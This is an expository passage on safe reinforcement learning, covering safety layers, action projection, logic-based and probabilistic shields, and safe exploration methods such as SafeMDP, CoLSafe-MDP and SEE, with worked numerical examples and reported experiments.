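At the pillar, the penalty for editing to the left is then 5 higher than for editing to the right. Doubling every reward value would double this difference and give safety less relative weight. The editor learns safety from a long-term critic, so it can act well before a danger becomes unavoidable. On 12 Safety Gym tasks and two racing tasks, Yu and colleagues aimed for at most one violation per 2,000 steps. On some tasks, the violation rate was up to 200 times lower than that of an unconstrained agent with similar reward. But the editor has to learn what is unsafe from scratch, so it causes violations during training.

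### Learning from proposed or executed actions

Once a layer changes actions, the critic can learn the value of either the action the policy proposed or the action the agent executed. In the first example, the layer turns every proposal between 0.4 and 1.0 into 0.4. All these proposals lead to the same reward and next state, so a critic trained on proposals should value them equally. If the best action is 0.2 and the policy proposes 0.9, the critic's values are flat around 0.9 and do not indicate which way the policy should move. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

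A critic trained on executed actions has data only up to 0.4, so its slope at 0.9 is a guess. Training must instead differentiate through the layer, which means multiplying the critic's slope at the executed action by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal. At 0.4, the critic's slope correctly points down toward 0.2. But lowering the proposal from 0.9 to 0.89 leaves the executed action at 0.4, so the product is zero and the policy again learns nothing.

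When the action has several parts, the layer removes only the component of the slope that points across the limit. With sensitivities of 0.4 and 0.3, it changes a slope of (1, 0) to (0.36, −0.48), which moves the action along the limit. The policy can improve in that direction but can't learn to move back from the limit.

In theory, both kinds of critic lead to the same best return. For algorithms that choose actions at random and learn only the values of states, Markgraf and colleagues prove that even the individual updates are identical. The updates can differ when the policy always proposes the same action in a given state. In that case the layer's zero slope is exact, but a learned critic is rarely perfectly flat, and its errors can leave a slope that keeps changing the policy.

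They tested this with TD3, an algorithm of that kind, on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, steadying a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. Training on proposed actions did clearly better on three of the tasks and about as well on the pendulum. Several runs that differentiated through the layer failed to converge.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 1, if the layer executes 0.4, the penalty is 0.36 for proposing 1.0 and only 0.01 for proposing 0.5, which pushes the policy toward the limit. A penalty on the present step alone moves the policy only as far as the limit. Markgraf and colleagues train a separate critic on the sum of future penalties, which can move the policy further inside. With the better of these two penalties, differentiating through the layer matched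 or beat penalized training on proposed actions on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce the best achievable return. The filter must leave every safe action unchanged and replace every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if the agent can avoid failure forever after taking it. The filter can substitute any safe action, because the agent can learn to propose the best one itself.

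At the pillar, this means learning to propose 20° right. The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but a particular algorithm may not find it. Projection turns every proposal between 10° left and 5° right into 10° left, so the value stays at 4 across that range, then jumps to 9. A policy that improves by small steps from 2° right will not find the higher value unless it explores past 5° right.

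Adding the filter only after training avoids these difficulties but creates a larger one, because the policy never learns what the filter does to its actions. On a Safety Gym task that rewards a car for driving in a circle, FAITH achieved a return of 19.20 when the policy learned from the results of its filtered actions and 8.96 when it did not. A policy trained from scratch with a finished, fixed filter reached 18.46, so most of the benefit came from letting the policy adapt to the filter.

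## Shields: blocking actions with a model of the environment

A safety layer that looks one step ahead can accept an action after which a collision is inevitable, as it did with the vehicle that could no longer brake. A shield avoids this by using a model of the environment to determine which states still allow the agent to avoid failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to learning agents from earlier work, where engineers used them to enforce rules on other kinds of software. Unlike a learned safety critic, a shield needs no examples of failure, because the designer computes it before training begins.

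### From a safety rule to permitted actions

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and has to learn to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer writes these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so the rule about the water level is

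G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100),

and the rule for a valve that has just closed is

G( (open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed) ).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A matching formula sets the same requirement for opening.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model with a finite number of states that allows for everything the real environment can do. In the tank's abstraction, between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 liter flows out. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use, which does not affect safety.

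A program then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. For the tank, this game has 602 states. At every turn, the environment makes any move the abstraction allows, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does.

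*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, describes how to find this region by working backward. The program first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which, whatever action the agent takes, the environment's response could lead to a marked state. It repeats this second step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states are the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if it keeps the agent inside that region whatever the environment does next.

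For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. At 94 liters, three seconds of inflow at 2 liters per second with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because three seconds of outflow after closing it at 3 liters could empty the tank. Both thresholds come from solving the game and appear in neither the rule nor the abstraction.

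On the cliff grid, the same procedure blocks exactly the eleven moves that lead into the cliff. A Q-learning agent that explores with ε = 0.1 would never fall during training and could still learn the 13-step path. However, someone has to supply the procedure with a map of the cliff.

### Listing safe actions or correcting the choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy that cannot be retrained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

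When a shield replaces an action, Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving the proposed action either a punishment or the reward that the replacement earned. Suppose the agent in cell [2,4] of the cliff grid proposes stepping down and the shield moves it right instead. If the proposed action gets the replacement's reward, the agent learns a value of −8 for both moves and may step into the cliff once the shield is removed. A punishment would lower the value of stepping down, but it does not guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training in either case.

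A post-posed shield that replaces a bad proposal with an arbitrary safe action wastes what the agent knows about the alternatives. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list, and chooses one itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. In cell [2,4], different lists have these results:

| Ranked list | Executed action | Value with perfect play afterwards |
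|---|---|---|
| right, up, left | right | −8 |
| down, right, up | right | −8 |
| down, left, right | left | −10 |
| down | the shield's own choice | −8 or −10 |

All four lists are safe because the shield skips the step into the cliff. Ranking that step first does not reduce the reward if the best action comes next. Ranking left above right lowers the reward by 2 points, and the shield does not prevent this. Only the order of the safe actions affects the reward, as in Gros and colleagues' method of choosing the highest-valued action within a safe set.

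A list also lets the agent learn faster, since one step can update the values of several actions. If all three actions on a list are unsafe, the agent can update the values of those three and of the action the shield executes.

### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee holds if the real environment does only what the abstraction allows, the rule covers every kind of harm that matters, the agent starts in the winning region, and the shield receives correct information about the current state. It does not depend on the agent's reward values, their ranking or the learning algorithm. Adding 100 to every action value on the cliff grid would not change the shield's decisions.

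A shield depends on an accurate abstraction. If the map wrongly shows solid ground at [3,4], the shield permits the step down from [2,4], however low the agent ranks it. If the map shows a cliff where there is none, the shield blocks a safe move every time. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with a vision system. A shield can keep the vehicle out of every state labeled "collision", but it can't ensure that the cameras recognize an obstacle.

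The tank's shield also stops restricting the agent once the water behaves in a way the abstraction rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the agent, because no strategy can be expected to work in an environment that contradicts the abstraction. If a broken pipe let out 5 liters per second, the shield would permit every action when the tank was in most danger.

Under these assumptions, the shield blocks only the actions it must block to guarantee safety. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the abstraction and all observations so far in which the action could lead to a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. A coarser abstraction is consistent with more environments, so the shield blocks more actions.

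Shielding also preserves an algorithm's convergence proof if the shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP. This requires the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. At the same water level, the shield may accept or reject closing the valve, depending on how long the valve has been open, so an agent that saw only the level could not predict which. When the shield has to choose an action itself, it must do so with fixed probabilities throughout training.

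### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Computing a shield took at most 2 seconds in the experiments for which they report a time. They show the learning results as curves and don't give final numbers.

In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit colored regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15 × 9 grid, it also had to avoid an opponent that circled the center. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. In the larger grid, only the robot that submitted lists of three actions and wasn't punished for rejected ones found the best path. Shielded robots that submitted a single action or were punished were just as safe but settled on worse paths.

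The car had to drive clockwise around a block, turning by at most 7.5 degrees per step. Its shield used only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, which was enough to prevent every crash. Without the shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early. The shield prevented all violations but did not change the score. On the water tank task, Q-learning and SARSA found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

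The researchers ran the tests in environments whose safety-relevant behavior they knew. The abstractions of both grids were exact. In *Seaquest*, the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen.

### When a rare slip rules out every route

The game treats anything the environment might do as a move an opponent could choose. Suppose that in one step out of forty, the agent on the cliff grid slips down instead of making its intended move. An opponent could make it slip every time, so even from the top row, three slips in a row would put it in the cliff. Every cell above the cliff is therefore outside the winning region. The shield confines the agent to the first column, where slipping only returns it to the start, so it never reaches the goal. Yet the danger from the top row is small, since three consecutive slips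 have a probability of 1 in 64,000.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the opponent with probabilities. For each action, their program calculates the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent can achieve after taking it. This value is like those that safety critics learn, but it comes from a model instead of trial and error. The shield then needs a rule for how much risk is acceptable.

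Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one in the same state. An action passes if

δ × its risk ≤ the lowest risk in the state,

where δ is a factor between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0, everything passes.

They tested the shield on *Pac-Man*, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They first recorded how ghosts moved in small mazes and used these observations to estimate the probabilities of their moves. The shield's model left out the dots, which reduced the number of states in one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². The shield looked only ten steps ahead. The table shows averages over 300 training games.

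| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but the shielded agent rarely won against three or four ghosts. The ghosts could slowly surround it, and ten steps of warning were too few to prevent this. The agent was simple and measured little more than its distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was close, so a better agent might gain less from a shield. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

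### Relative and absolute limits

A designer could also apply the factor δ to the probability of staying safe, allowing an action if its probability is at least δ times the highest one. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 and δ = 0.95, the threshold is about 0.94, so the first two actions pass. If all three probabilities are halved, the threshold halves too and the same two actions pass. An absolute threshold of 0.9 would allow the same two actions at the original probabilities but block all three after the halving.

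| Probabilities of staying safe | Factor of 0.95 on safety | Factor of 0.95 on risk (Jansen and colleagues) | Absolute limit of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 | first two pass | only the first passes | first two pass |
| 0.495, 0.475, 0.30 | first two pass | first two pass | none pass |

Jansen and colleagues' rule gives a different result because it compares risks. In the first row, the risks are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40. The second action is five times as risky as the first, so it fails. In the second row, the risks are 0.505, 0.525 and 0.70. The second action is only 4% riskier than the first, so it passes. The rule therefore allows larger increases in risk as the situation becomes more dangerous. An action's risk can exceed the lowest available risk by about 0.0005 when that lowest risk is 0.01, and by about 0.026 when it is 0.5. If one action carries no risk, the rule blocks every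 action that carries any, as a classical shield does.

A relative rule on risk needs the model to estimate the ratios between the actions' risks correctly, which requires more than the correct order but less than the correct values. If the model underestimates every risk by half, the ratios stay the same and the shield blocks the same actions as it would with correct estimates. An absolute limit would then permit actions with up to twice the intended risk. If the model underestimates the risk of only one action, either rule can fail.

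A relative rule always allows at least the safest action, so it doesn't reveal when even that action is likely to end in disaster. The filter based on action gaps has the same weakness. An absolute limit blocks every action in such a state, which exposes the danger, but the designer then has to specify what the agent should do. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

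### Risks that add up

A shield with either kind of limit can approve every step of a policy that is unsafe as a whole. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step task in which action A is harmless, action B causes a failure with probability 0.1, and the total probability of failure may not exceed 0.1. An absolute shield permits B at the first step, because the agent can take A from then on and stay within the limit. It permits B at each later step for the same reason, because it does not count the risk already taken. An agent that takes B every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Jansen and colleagues' relative rule would never permit B, because A has no risk, even though taking B once would stay within the limit.

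The relative rule can also let risk build up when every action carries some risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the safest policy fails with probability 0.1. The agent makes two decisions, and a risky choice at just one of them raises that probability to 0.19. A factor of 0.5 permits both risky choices, because each is less than twice as dangerous as its alternative. An agent that makes both fails with probability 0.271, above a limit of 0.2.

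Tracking past risk does not fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always keep the probability of failure within a limit between 0 and 1 and also leave every safe policy unchanged. In their counterexample, chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and each side offers one harmless action and one that always causes failure. With a limit of 0.5, a policy may take the harmful action on only one side, whichever it is, but a policy that takes it on both sides always fails. When the agent arrives on the left and proposes the harmful action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. Permitting the action on both sides allows the policy that always fails, while blocking it on either side interferes with an acceptable policy.

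An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the other side, so it permits the harmful action on both sides. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks the action on both. Heck and colleagues found that in practice the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a classical shield, while the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

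They therefore propose building a shield gradually, starting with one that permits only the safest actions. After each episode, a program checks the agent's proposals and adds each one to the permitted choices only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows still meets the limit. In the example, whichever side the agent reaches first gets the permission, and the other side never does. The order of the proposals therefore matters, and a useless early permission can use up risk that a better one would need later. New permissions also have to wait until the next episode. If they applied at once, the shield would permit the harmful action on whichever side the agent reached in the first episode, and that episode would be certain to end in failure.

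### Shields computed from recordings

All these guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are correct, but in many applications a program has to estimate them from data. In 2023, Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli tried an approximate form of shielding on Atari games. Their method estimated how likely a violation was by simulating possible futures in a learned model, so the shield's reliability depended on the accuracy of that model's predictions.

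Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give each estimated probability a margin of error and assume the worst within it. If an action appears N times in the recordings, the margin on either side of the estimate is

√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ),

where δ_T is the permitted probability that this one interval misses the true value. Suppose the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the designer accepts a 10% chance that any interval is wrong. Each transition then gets δ_T = 0.0001. After 100 recorded trials the margin is 0.22, and after 10,000 it is 0.022. If the action could in principle cause a failure but never did in 100 trials, its failure probability could still be as high as 0.22, so a limit of 0.2 would block it. A shield that assumes the worst thus turns missing data into false-unsafe errors.

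In return, it makes false-safe errors unlikely. With probability at least 90%, every action the shield permits is within the limit, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The proof assumes that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and that every state has at least one action within the limit. In practice, when no action is within the limit, the program permits those closest to it, and the guarantee no longer applies. Like the other shields that evaluate each state separately, this one does not count past risk.

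Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with an algorithm called SPIBB. SPIBB improves on the policy that produced the recorded data, but copies that policy wherever an action appears too rarely to judge. Because the original policy may itself be unsafe, they removed the actions the shield blocks before SPIBB copied it. They ran every experiment 1,000 times on four tasks, including an icy lake with holes and a small *Pac-Man* maze.

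The shield helped most when recordings were scarce. In *Pac-Man*, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On the lake, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The shield's caution did little harm, because the unshielded policies didn't reach the goal either and also fell into holes. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded policies performed about equally well.

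### Shields that improve during training

An agent that collects its own data has a harder problem, because the shield limits which data it can collect. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with no data and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The designer must again supply the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The shield permits an action if the probability of a violation within the next 100 steps can be kept to 5% or less. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose violation probability is within 1 percentage point of the lowest available.

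At first every interval is wide, so almost every action appears unsafe and the shield nearly always falls back on the safest ones. In three of the five test environments, the agent's reward dropped after the first update because the permitted actions had changed and the policy no longer suited them. The reward recovered as the policy adapted.

The wide intervals can also put actions in the wrong order. Suppose the agent has often taken a route with a true risk of 8% and a risk interval of 7% to 9%. Another route has a true risk of 2%, but the agent has hardly tried it, so its interval is 0% to 25%. Under the worst-case assumption, both routes exceed the 5% limit, and the fallback permits only the familiar route because its upper bound of 9% is lower than 25%. As with a learned veto, the agent never finds out that the other route is safer.

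Brorholt and colleagues observed this effect in a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths. The shield kept the agent on a familiar route, and about 8% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe despite the 5% limit. An optimistic shield, which uses the best value in each interval, would allow the unfamiliar route in the example. It would also allow that route if its true risk were 20%, until enough failures had raised the estimate.

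To escape the trap, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in the 5% of steps in which it explores, when it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Their method therefore does not guarantee safety during training. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent stopped looking for new routes once it had found an acceptable one, and in two environments it missed better ones. With unrestricted exploration, the agent caused about as many violations in most environments as one whose shield used the true probabilities, but the paper shows these counts only as curves.

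A shield can make a trained policy much safer when risky behavior brings more reward. In an environment called "gravity", the agent collects rewards close to a source of gravity that may pull it in. After training, the unshielded policy scored 30.4 points but crashed in 99% of its episodes, even though crashes had been penalized during training. The shielded policy scored 8.3 points and crashed in about 4% of its episodes.

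The result depends heavily on how far ahead the shield looks. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the risky road, and 40% of its episodes were unsafe. At 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes. Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. Compared with updating every 1,000 episodes, updating every 250 gave much worse results in an environment where the agent had to walk around a predator, but higher rewards in an environment with sinkholes.

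The default settings also lack the statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues usually estimated intervals with a method that narrows them faster but does not ensure that they contain the true probabilities. The method that does ensure this needed more data, and its intervals sometimes never became narrow enough for the shield to stop using its fallback.

### Does a shield prevent useful exploration?

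Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can slow learning as well as speed it up. An agent may understand its task better after visiting unsafe states, and a strict shield can keep it from discovering the best policy. In their review, they demonstrate both effects with simulated drones that deliver packages.

In one demonstration, the hard part of the drone's task was avoiding a second drone, which the shield assumed was trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent had no collisions and learned to make the delivery in much less time than the unshielded agent.

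In the other demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. The shields limited the risk of hitting a building within the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. With a limit of 0, the drone flew all the way around a building and earned less. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more than with no shield or a limit of 0. The objection therefore applies mainly to shields that tolerate no risk, at least in this small example.

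The review proposes several remedies for problems with shields that correct actions after the agent has chosen them. The shield can pick a replacement similar to the original action, although the nearest safe action may lead to a dead end, as in the example of the robot at the pillar. It can also use a ranked list of actions, which worked best in the larger 2017 grid experiment. The agent should credit the reward to the action the shield executed rather than the one it rejected.

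Könighofer and colleagues also suggest tightening the risk limit during training when the agent's new behavior approaches danger, and loosening it as the agent becomes more skilled. Jansen and colleagues similarly weakened the shield in *Pac-Man* whenever the agent stopped making progress. But the convergence proof requires the shield's restrictions to stay fixed. A designer who adjusts the limit, or recomputes the shield from new data, loses the convergence guarantee until the changes stop.

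## Exploring outward from a set of states known to be safe

The shields that estimate probabilities from recordings treat each transition separately, so a hundred harmless trials of one move provide no evidence about the move next to it. In many physical problems this wastes information. If a rover on Mars measures a gentle slope, the slope half a meter away is probably gentle too. An agent can therefore explore by starting in a small set of states known to be safe, taking measurements there, and entering neighboring states only after working out that they must also be safe.

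### The way back

A state can be harmless in itself but impossible to return from. The floor of a crater may be flat, but a rover that slides down a loose slope to reach it can't climb back out. In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel therefore restricted their agent to exploring in ways that leave it able, with at least a chosen probability, to return to where it started.

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause published in 2015, searches for the best setting of a system and tries only settings that are safe with high probability. This problem is simpler because an engineer can switch a machine from any setting to any other, so returnability doesn't matter. SafeMDP, which Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Krause published in 2016, extends the approach to agents that have to travel between states. A new state must be safe with high probability, be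 reachable from the current safe set, and have a way back through states that are also safe with high probability.

A program can find the states with a way back by working in rounds. It first keeps the tested states from which one move leads into the old safe set. In each later round, it adds the tested states from which one move leads to a state it has already kept, and it stops when a round adds nothing. It never adds the crater floor, however flat it is, because there is no way back from it.

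### Bounds, smoothness and the safety test

SafeOpt and SafeMDP use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that turns a few measurements into an estimate for every other point. Each estimate has a standard deviation, which is larger further from the measured points. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the estimate gives a lower confidence bound, and adding the same amount gives an upper one. If the multiple is large enough, the true values lie between the bounds everywhere with high probability, for example 95%.

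The test also needs a limit on how fast safety can change. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its value never changes by more than L per unit of distance. For example, if a road's gradient never exceeds 10%, its height is Lipschitz continuous with L = 0.1, so two points 50 meters apart differ in height by at most 5 meters.

Let g(s) be the safety value of a state s, with higher values safer, and let h be the lowest acceptable value. If l(s′) is the lower bound at a state s′ in the safe set, a new state s passes the test when

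l(s′) − L × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h.

With a lower bound of 0.6, a limit of 0 and an assumed L of 2, the test certifies every state within a distance of 0.3. If the true L is 4, the measurement supports a radius of only 0.15. On a flat map, three quarters of the certified area is then unsupported, and the safety value at the edge of that area could be as low as −0.6. If the true L is 1, states up to 0.6 away are safe, and the test makes false-unsafe errors on those beyond 0.3.

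The test works only if the signal falls gradually as the agent nears danger. Suppose the agent on the cliff grid can measure a signal that is 1 on solid ground and −1 in the cliff. The signal can drop by 2 between neighboring cells, so L must be at least 2. Even an exact measurement of 1 then gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 for the next cell, so the agent never leaves its starting set. If the agent could measure the distance to the nearest cliff cell, L would be 1. With a safety limit of 1, an agent that measured a distance of 3 could certify every cell up to two steps away.

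### Why no unsafe state enters the set

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses this test in an algorithm called CoLSafe-MDP. The agent knows where each move leads, but has only noisy measurements of how rewarding and how safe the states are.

The safety proof first bounds the chance that any confidence interval ever misses its true value. A grid with 400 states has 800 unknown quantities, a reward and a safety value for each state. If the interval for each quantity has at most a δ/800 chance of ever missing, the chance that any of them ever misses is at most δ.

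The rest is an induction. The starting states are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every state in the present set is safe and that a new state s passes the test because of some s′ in the set. Then

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L × distance ≥ l(s′) − L × distance ≥ h.

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz assumption, the second from the lower bound, and the third from the test. The enlarged set is therefore also safe, and the same argument applies to every later set. Since the agent moves only inside the set, it visits no unsafe state during the run, with probability at least 1 − δ.

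This is much stronger than a limit on average cost, but δ covers only failures caused by measurement noise, not those caused by a wrong value of L. If safety changes faster than the designer assumed, the first inequality fails and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

### What is worth trying and what may be tried

The lower bounds decide where the agent may go, and the upper bounds show where it might be worth going. Suppose the limit is 0 and three states have these bounds, with distance already taken into account:

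| Lower bound on safety | Upper bound on safety | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | The agent may enter |
| −0.2 | 0.9 | The agent stays out but measures nearby, since the state may be safe |
| −0.8 | −0.1 | The agent ignores the state |

In its first phase, CoLSafe-MDP looks for certified states that border states not yet certified as safe. It visits the one with the widest confidence interval, where a new measurement should be most informative. Once all the intervals in the certified set are narrow enough, it stops expanding the set and looks for reward.

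The agent then ranks its options by their upper bounds on reward. If one certified state has an estimated reward of 0.5 ± 0.05 and another 0.4 ± 0.3, their upper bounds are 0.55 and 0.7, so the agent tries the second state first. If that state's reward turns out to be low, the new measurements lower its upper bound and the agent switches to the other. Overestimating a reward therefore wastes some time, but the agent corrects the error as it collects measurements.

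Raising every upper bound on reward by 0.2 would not change this ranking unless some of them reached the algorithm's cap on rewards. But the same increase in every lower bound on safety would admit the second state in the table, which may be unsafe. The level of the upper bounds on safety also matters, because the agent gives up on a safe state if its upper bound is too low.

### Cheaper estimates

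The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ (lambda) of a state. The program keeps a few running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby states, so the time per update does not grow with the number of measurements.

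The average has an error that more data can't remove, because measurements from up to λ away may differ from the true value by Lλ. In the grid experiment, L was 0.08, λ was 1, the noise level was 0.04 and δ was 5%. With these settings, the average is within 0.33 of the true value after one nearby measurement, within 0.14 after ten and within 0.10 after a hundred, but the error bound never falls below 0.08.

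This leftover error weakens the guarantee on reward. The final policy's discounted return is at most 2b/(1 − γ) below that of the best safe policy, where b is the permitted error and must be larger than Lλ. With γ = 0.99, this bound exceeds 16. If rewards are at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 100, so the theorem alone does not rule out a rather poor policy.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, a Gaussian-process method that Akifumi Wachi and Yanan Sui introduced in 2020. On a 20 × 20 grid with random rewards and safety values, both methods reached similar rewards without a safety violation. CoLSafe-MDP took far less computing time but needed more steps, because its wider bounds expand the safe set more slowly.

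Another test compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP on a 40 × 40 map of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe and about a sixth of the cells were too steep. Exploration took CoLSafe-MDP 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, and the later phase took 35 seconds, compared with 76. CoLSafe-MDP's final policy had a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for SNO-MDP. CoLSafe-MDP had no violations and SNO-MDP had one, but that difference is too small to show which is safer.

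The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP. The first figure can't be right for this map, which has only 1,600 cells, so the claim of nearly three times as many safe states needs checking. The agent used the same L of 0.08 as on the artificial grid, and Murali and colleagues don't report whether the terrain is that smooth.

### How the safe region and the model grow together

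A rover may also not know where its moves lead, for example because its wheels slip by an unknown amount. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) represent this uncertainty with an uncertain model, which lists all the next states that each action might lead to. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state meets the safety constraint, and every next state that the model allows from these pairs has at least one action in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone can therefore always continue safely.

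A more precise model allows a larger feasible zone, and a larger zone gives the agent more places to collect data that improve the model. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Equilibrium Exploration (SEE), alternates between expanding the zone and refining the model. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, tries the actions in that zone, and replaces each list of possible next states with the state it observed. It then uses Lipschitz continuity to shorten the lists outside the zone.

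Suppose positions above 6.5 are unsafe. An action inside the zone takes the agent to position 5, and a similar action at a distance of 0.5 lies outside the zone. Under the initial model, the second action may lead anywhere from 2 to 8. With L = 2, its result can differ from 5 by at most 1, so the range shrinks to between 4 and 6. If the agent can continue safely from everywhere in that range, the action joins the zone. With L = 4, the range would be 3 to 7, which includes unsafe positions, so the action would stay outside.

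Yang and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. The largest zone under a model can grow only if the model becomes more precise about an action outside the zone, but all the data come from inside. Without continuity, the model could not use those data to learn anything about actions outside the zone.

To find the largest zone, SEE gives each action a danger value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the earliest violation, assuming the agent acts as well as it can and the uncertain outcomes are as bad as the model allows. The value is zero only if no violation ever follows. SEE rejects any action with a value above zero, so it rules out actions that lead to distant failures, which a safety critic can miss because of discounting.

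The zone never shrinks between rounds, and the model never becomes less precise. In a finite problem, the process ends at an equilibrium where neither can improve the other. The final zone may be smaller than the one an agent with perfect knowledge would find, because some safe actions can't be certified from inside it. The agent usually can't reach a separate safe region on the far side of a dangerous one.

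In one test, the agent controlled a simulated vehicle on a line, with positions, speeds and pushes in whole numbers. The true L was 1.73.

| Assumed L | Rounds until the end | Share of the largest truly feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 16% stopped exploration almost completely. Part of the reason is probably the whole-number grid, where different states are 1, 1.41, 2 or more apart. For two actions at a distance of 1, values of 1.73 and 1.90 both rule out results that are 2 apart, but a value of 2.00 allows them.

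The agent's starting knowledge mattered just as much. SEE found the whole zone when the agent knew the exact effects of its actions within a distance of 2 from the resting state, but only 0.44% of it when the agent knew them within a distance of 1. With the default settings, SEE found 52% of the largest zone for a pendulum and 96% for a vehicle steering around an obstacle.

The agent never broke a constraint in these tests. But Yang and colleagues built the initial models around the true dynamics, so the models were certain to include the true outcomes. They also assume that the agent can start from any state, which a real machine rarely can. Shortening the lists as far as possible is computationally hard, so SEE uses an approximation. Even this takes time proportional to the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so all three test problems were small.

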